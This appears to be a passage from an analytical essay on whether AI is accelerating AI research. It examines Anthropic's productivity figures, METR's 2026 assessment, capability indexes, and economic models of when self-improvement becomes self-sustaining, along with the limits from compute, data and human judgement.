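Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but without Claude the company would probably have put them off again, so Claude didn't save it four years of work.

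### Researcher productivity

Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that Anthropic's code figures imply that its researchers are more than twice as productive. He assumes that they used to spend half their time coding, and that their output follows a standard economic formula:

output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

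The formula assumes a particular value for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work, such as thinking and planning, so Kwa tried other values.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Increase in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

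The last column barely changes because each case has to produce the same eightfold increase in code. If code is of little use without other work, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free up time for everything else. If code can replace other work, researchers spend most of their time on it, so a smaller speed-up in coding produces the same amount.

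All of this depends on researchers writing the extra code because it is worth their time. If every project instead needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only double the number of projects and the amount of useful code. The other six-eighths of the new code would be waste. Kwa acknowledges that some of the new code may be barely useful, and that people may write code because AI has made it fun.

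AI-written code may also be longer. In a METR experiment with early-2025 models, developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. If the same were true at Anthropic, and AI helped less with high-stakes code, productivity would have risen by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that length explains much of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and he doesn't think newer models' code is much longer.

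His central estimate is a factor of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with both his assumptions and his conclusion.

Researchers give higher numbers when asked directly. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees, and the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold gain would require AI to be as valuable as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay calls this very unlikely.

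People tend to report speed when asked about value. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about both. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might not matter much to the project.

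Even the lower figures may be too high. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical.

A more productive researcher still needs compute to test ideas. Kwa cites a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to

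(labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

With compute unchanged, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive would make research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require them to be about 3.5 times as productive. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, even if its researchers were more than twice as productive.

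### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence on the pace of capability is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

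Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. METR is funded by donations and took no payment (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press), but it did receive free use of Anthropic's models. It saw test scores for unreleased models, but it neither requested nor received access to the models themselves (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

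The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Indexes of this type estimate an ability *θ* for every model and a difficulty *b* for every question. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and a model two units above it is right 88 per cent of the time. Because models and questions share one scale, no model has to take every test, and developers can add harder tests when the old ones become too easy.

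*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the second line's slope by the first's.

METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

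The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or scale. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed stretch or compress different parts of the index, so the estimate ranges from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the difference could be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. In the first case, the figure of 1.9 would exaggerate the acceleration.

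A single unusually good model can also look like faster growth. Suppose scores rise by 10 points a year, one new model jumps 5 points above the trend, and later models again gain 10 points a year. A line fitted to the few models around the jump will be too steep, and only later models can correct it. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one jump at Claude Mythos Preview could explain the scores if only public models are counted. Newer unreleased models make that explanation less likely, because their scores keep rising at the faster rate.

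Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they said a true speedup near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They based this judgment partly on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says it removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster.

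The hidden evidence may not resolve the question. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

### Anthropic's own estimates

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of 2, the threshold in the company's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

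Brinsa writes that the private version of the August report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

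METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

### What caused the acceleration

Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up enough. METR saw internal data on the compute used in each kind of training and is confident that compute growth doesn't explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this as one of its firmer conclusions.

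The estimate of AI's contribution is much less firm. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure, and one interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Even with training compute ruled out, the compute that researchers use to test ideas could also explain part of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that accounting for experiment compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

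Greenblatt's formula shows roughly why. If labour and experiment compute increase by the same factor, labour contributes 55 per cent of the resulting speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent would leave about 44 per cent for AI's help with research.

Experiment compute is an outside input, so a feedback loop that needs more of it every year isn't closed. That is true even if the extra compute became worth buying only because AI made researchers faster, though one could credit AI with the rest of the speedup for that reason.

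### Working backwards to researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, uses its result to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. Models improve through larger training runs and better methods. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and only methods sped up, doubling the overall rate of progress would require methods to improve three times as fast. If methods contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

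She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in research pace, or a factor of 4 to 9. Her final guess is a factor of about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds it striking that this figure agrees with her own estimate, but neither number is very strong evidence for the other. Her estimate assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, and more compute for experiments would reduce the labour increase that her calculation requires. METR treats the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

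The result is also very sensitive to the starting figure. If models were improving only 1.4 times as fast, methods that had contributed half of earlier progress would need to improve 1.8 times as fast. Squaring that gives about a 3.2-fold increase in productivity, close to Kwa's estimate.

### Reasoning models as a rival explanation

Capability growth has sped up before, apparently without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. At that time, Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

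Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined the change more closely by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity by a finite date. The researchers repeatedly fitted each curve to earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next six months.

Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch's index, a mathematics index and METR's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human and still be completed by a model 50% of the time. Two separate straight lines fit the data best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. If this fit is right, a new kind of training raised the rate of progress once, and growth was steady before and after.

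The data can't rule out continuing acceleration, since several upward-bending curves also did well. The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The arrival of reasoning models can't by itself explain METR's result, because METR found faster growth from October 2025. But it may have inflated the ratio. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it probably mixes slower growth from older models with faster growth from reasoning models. If scores rose by 10 points a year in the first half of the baseline period and by 20 in the second, the average would be 15, and continued growth at 20 would look like a 1.33-fold acceleration. A one-off jump in the middle of the period would instead make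 the baseline steeper and lower the ratio.

The 2024 episode also shows that one change in training methods can nearly double the rate of progress. A similar change may have contributed in late 2025, when METR thinks factors other than AI were important.

### Tasks with clear answers

METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, in which someone has already set the goal and a test can grade the result. Developers can use the same kinds of test as rewards in training, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do research. Epoch's three accelerating measures also mainly cover programming and mathematics. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the strongest models harder to measure.

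In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tried to test a wider range of abilities by using much longer tasks than before, as well as more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review's account, reports continued exponential progress in some abilities but weaker results where models needed judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

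There is some evidence that Claude's research judgment is improving too. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's suggestion in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had made poor decisions, so these results don't mean that Claude has better research judgment than they do.

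## Whether AI research by AI can sustain its own acceleration

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, over a period when the company's staff and compute were also growing. This speedup doesn't establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining, which would require the rate of improvement to keep rising even if staff and compute stopped growing.

A one-off speed-up doesn't meet that condition. If a new tool doubles the speed of research but never improves, the growth rate doubles once, then starts to fall again because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra similarly argues that because Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly the old rate, the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold progress at its new pace.

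### From better algorithms to faster research

Cunningham and colleagues model this with algorithmic efficiency as the central quantity. Efficiency is higher when reaching a given capability takes less training compute. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

The model has three elasticities:

- *c* is the percentage rise in capability when efficiency rises by 1 per cent and training compute stays the same.
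- *h* is the percentage rise in the pace of discovery when capability rises by 1 per cent. The pace of discovery is the amount of efficiency that research adds per year.
- *s* is the percentage change in the pace of discovery when efficiency rises by 1 per cent and capability stays the same. A value below 1 means that ideas are getting harder to find, because the same pace of research no longer adds the same percentage each year.

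A 1 per cent rise in efficiency therefore changes the pace of discovery by *s* per cent directly and by *h* × *c* per cent through more capable AI. Acceleration sustains itself if

*s* + *hc* > 1.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, *s* alone is well below 1, so self-sustaining acceleration depends on whether help from AI can make up the difference.

Suppose *s* is 0.5 and *c* is 2. If *h* is 0.2, the total is 0.9, just below the threshold. If *h* is 0.4, the total is 1.3. In both cases the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

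| Doublings so far | Growth rate (total 0.9) | Next doubling takes | Growth rate (total 1.3) | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12 months | 100% | 12 months |
| 1 | 93% | 12.9 months | 123% | 9.7 months |
| 5 | 71% | 17 months | 283% | 4.2 months |
| 10 | 50% | 24 months | 800% | 1.5 months |

(Growth rates are relative to the starting rate.)

If the total stayed at 1.3 forever, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about five years. That is impossible, so the elasticities would have to fall eventually. AI has a less dramatic effect in the other case, but it still helps a great deal. Without AI, the total would be 0.5, and after ten doublings the growth rate would be only 3 per cent of its starting value.

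### The 15 per cent threshold

To estimate where AI stands now, Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition as a requirement that the product of three terms exceed 1. The first term is the return to research, or the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. The second term is how much capability rises with efficiency. They treat better algorithms as equivalent to more training compute, and each doubling of compute has added about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

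The third term is how much research effort rises with capability. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they work out how large it would need to be. If efficiency doubles, models gain 4.5 points. With a return of 1, research effort must also double to keep the growth rate from falling. Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. (That is in natural-log units. Compounded, it is closer to 17 per cent.)

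Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which over 16 points compounds at about 9 per cent per point.

Even 9 per cent is probably too high as an average, because the fourfold gain is self-reported and labour is only one input to research. Under Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, a fourfold gain in labour with no extra compute for experiments would make research 2.1 times as fast, or about 5 per cent per point.

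But the average can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average gain per point would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last 4 would have added 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### How firm the calibration is

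The effect of capability on research is the least certain input, but the return to research is also uncertain. The table shows how the threshold changes with several estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite, assuming research effort still triples every year.

| Efficiency growth per year | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
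| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 7% |

With the last estimate, AI would already be above the threshold. An error in the estimated growth of research effort could have the opposite effect. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year but efficiency isn't, the return is below 1 and the threshold is higher. I think the calibration is useful mainly for showing what to measure, and that its conclusion of "not yet" is weak.

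Better data may become available. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time, how compute is divided among uses, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's research AI performs and how it allocates compute. Neither figure directly measures how much one more point of capability adds to research. A randomised trial that gave researchers models of different strengths would measure this more directly.

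METR's later finding raises the estimate but doesn't settle the question. Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that gain is about 14 per cent per point, just below the threshold. The average would be lower if the newest internal models are more than 16 points ahead, as they probably are, or if extra compute for experiments explains much of the speed-up, as Tadepalli argues.

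Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds is still unresolved. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Temporary spurts

A loop can exceed the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can make only the second more efficient. As the second process uses less compute, the first soon accounts for most of the total.

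| Efficiency of the second process | Total efficiency | Effect of a further 1% improvement in the second process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.20% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

Total efficiency can at most double, however much the second process improves. The feedback also weakens because improvements in the second process barely affect the next model. Progress speeds up again only if AI also learns to improve the first process.

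A single component can also approach a limit. If a program uses 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster. It may help less with new architectures, which can require expensive training runs to test. Many of the first gains may therefore come from components with limited room for improvement.

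### Narrow and broad capability

The feedback loop in AI research needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. If AI gets rapidly better at those, gains in algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while progress on less measurable work stays steady.

In the model, broad capability accelerates only if it keeps benefiting from better algorithms. If the total is 1.3, as before, and each 1 per cent rise in efficiency reduces the elasticity of broad capability to efficiency by 0.4 per cent, the total for broad capability is 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9. Broad capability then doesn't accelerate, even though narrow capability does.

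The measured acceleration fits a narrow loop, since Epoch AI found it mostly in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. But narrow progress can also improve other abilities. For example, a system optimized only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn a new skill from very few examples, which would help with almost everything. However, if finding major new methods requires broad judgement, a narrow loop will run out of improvements it can find.

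### The reproduction number

Burtsev's reproduction number, introduced in the first section, is nearly the same comparison, written as a ratio. It divides the feedback that survives testing and deployment by the rate at which research gets harder. The condition *s* + *hc* > 1 can also be written as a ratio, *hc*/(1 − *s*) > 1. This ratio is 0.8 in the first worked case above and 1.6 in the second.

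Burtsev's model adds the time it takes for an improvement to reach the next model. An advance can grow in each development cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number, however much money and staff a laboratory adds. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, doubling takes almost two years, so a laboratory could cross the threshold well before anyone noticed.

Burtsev also simulates progress towards a fixed frontier. Without feedback, progress takes 24 years to get halfway, a pace he chose to match surveys that put human-level AI around 2050. He chose the feedback strengths for illustration, so the years aren't forecasts.

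| Feedback | Highest reproduction number | Years to 50% of the frontier | Further years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Weak | Below 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | Slightly above 1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Strong | Well above 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

With weak feedback, the number never rises above the threshold of 1, but the feedback still saves 22 years in total. With moderate feedback, the number is above 1 only briefly and falls back below it before the halfway point, but the lead gained in that period lasts.

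As the first section explained, improvements that pass between laboratories can also put a whole field above the threshold when no single laboratory is. For this to happen, the transfers must raise the other laboratories' future research productivity. The mathematics is sound, but nobody has measured how large the transfers are. A laboratory that catches up by copying a rival's model may add little that the rival can use. Secrecy also weakens the transfers. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's report partly to avoid helping competitors.

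### Compute for experiments

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

How much this limits the loop depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, a hundred times as much research labour with the same compute makes research about 12.6 times as fast, and adding more labour can speed it up without limit. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and the two inputs start out equally important, the same increase makes research only 1.98 times as fast, and the limit is a factor of two, for the same reason as in the example with two processes. Cunningham and colleagues discuss only one attempt to estimate this elasticity, and it was inconclusive.

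AI could ease the limit by choosing better experiments or using less compute for each one. But small experiments may not be enough, because some algorithms help only at large scale. In an extreme case, capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by the smaller of *T* and the algorithm's efficiency *A*. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect.

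There is evidence that past algorithmic progress has favoured large models, but perhaps only because developers expected more compute. If compute stopped growing, they would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work at the existing scale, with help from their AI systems. I think experimental compute is the most serious of the proposed limits, though it may slow the loop a great deal without stopping it.

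### Data

Another possible limit is data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better filtering of web text and more carefully made training tasks. If so, a model that invents better algorithms could still lack new data to learn from. They also cite the opposing view that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

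Better filtering of web text probably brings a largely one-time gain, while developers can keep creating new tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI can help design them. The earlier sections suggest that AI can produce useful training data in large quantities where a program or proof checker can judge the answers. Elsewhere, its mistakes can enter the data, and people or the outside world have to supply more of the information. Data therefore limits the narrow loop less than the broad one.

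### Human judgement

AI may also be poor at deciding what to research. If these decisions take up 10 per cent of researchers' time and AI can't help with them, making everything else instantaneous would speed up research at most tenfold.

The evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which AI-generated ideas for AI research earned high ratings compared with human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra, who in 2026 examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both judging what was worth trying and carrying it out.

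Neither study shows whether judgement improves with general capability. An idea can look good and still fail when someone tests it, and four attempts are a small sample. Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering rather than generating and prioritising research ideas, so rising scores don't show that AI is getting better at choosing what to research.

The evidence is more encouraging for questions that an experiment can settle. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Developers could train models on such predictions because experiments eventually show whether each one was right. Many safety proposals have no comparably clear test, so the loop could speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

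### The case for lossy self-improvement

In his Interconnects essay, Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects friction to keep progress roughly linear. He first argues that AI can automate only narrow research. He says more than 90 per cent of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging other abilities. An agent that optimises a single score may do the easy part quickly and then make the model worse overall.

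His second argument is that adding more agents helps less and less. A researcher can benefit from directing three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Letting agents direct themselves doesn't fully solve this, because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas.

A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe supports this argument. It compared the cost of using human labour and AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' result came from a single run, on a program that people had already optimised heavily.

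This is good evidence against getting unlimited progress by running one model for longer, but weaker evidence against the wider loop, in which a better model replaces the old one. If each new model can find improvements that the last one missed, progress can continue even though every model reaches a plateau. The outcome depends on whether the later plateaus are high enough to make up for the harder problems that remain.

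Lambert's third argument is that people will still decide who gets compute and which large projects to fund. He doesn't consider this a substantial friction by itself, but it makes a company unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to an isolated AI system.

His forecast is harder to test than it sounds, because steady growth on the Epoch index corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. METR's finding doesn't refute him, since he also expected 2026 to feel like a huge step. A one-time jump from coding agents could look the same for a year as the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. Later, the pace of progress would settle at a new level if the jump was one-time, but would keep increasing without more staff or compute if the acceleration was self-sustaining.

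### Revenue that buys more compute

Better models also bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This separate feedback loop doesn't meet the strict definition of self-sustaining acceleration, which holds compute fixed, but it could still make AI progress speed up.

Under Cunningham and colleagues' combined condition, the contributions of the research and economic loops must together exceed 1. On their calibration, the research loop contributes about 0.56. If companies reinvested extra revenue in proportion, a 7 per cent rise in revenue per point on the capability index would supply the rest. That is a modest requirement, but nobody has measured how much revenue an extra point brings in. Companies' spending also depends largely on investors, who pay for expected revenue and could change their minds.

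Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic makes up more of it.

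For example, suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

The economic loop is also slower than the research loop. A better algorithm can go into the next training run, while a data centre needs land, power, chips and often local consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Investment in AI also can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever. If productivity doesn't rise fast enough to pay for ever larger training runs, funding will run out even if the algorithms are still improving.
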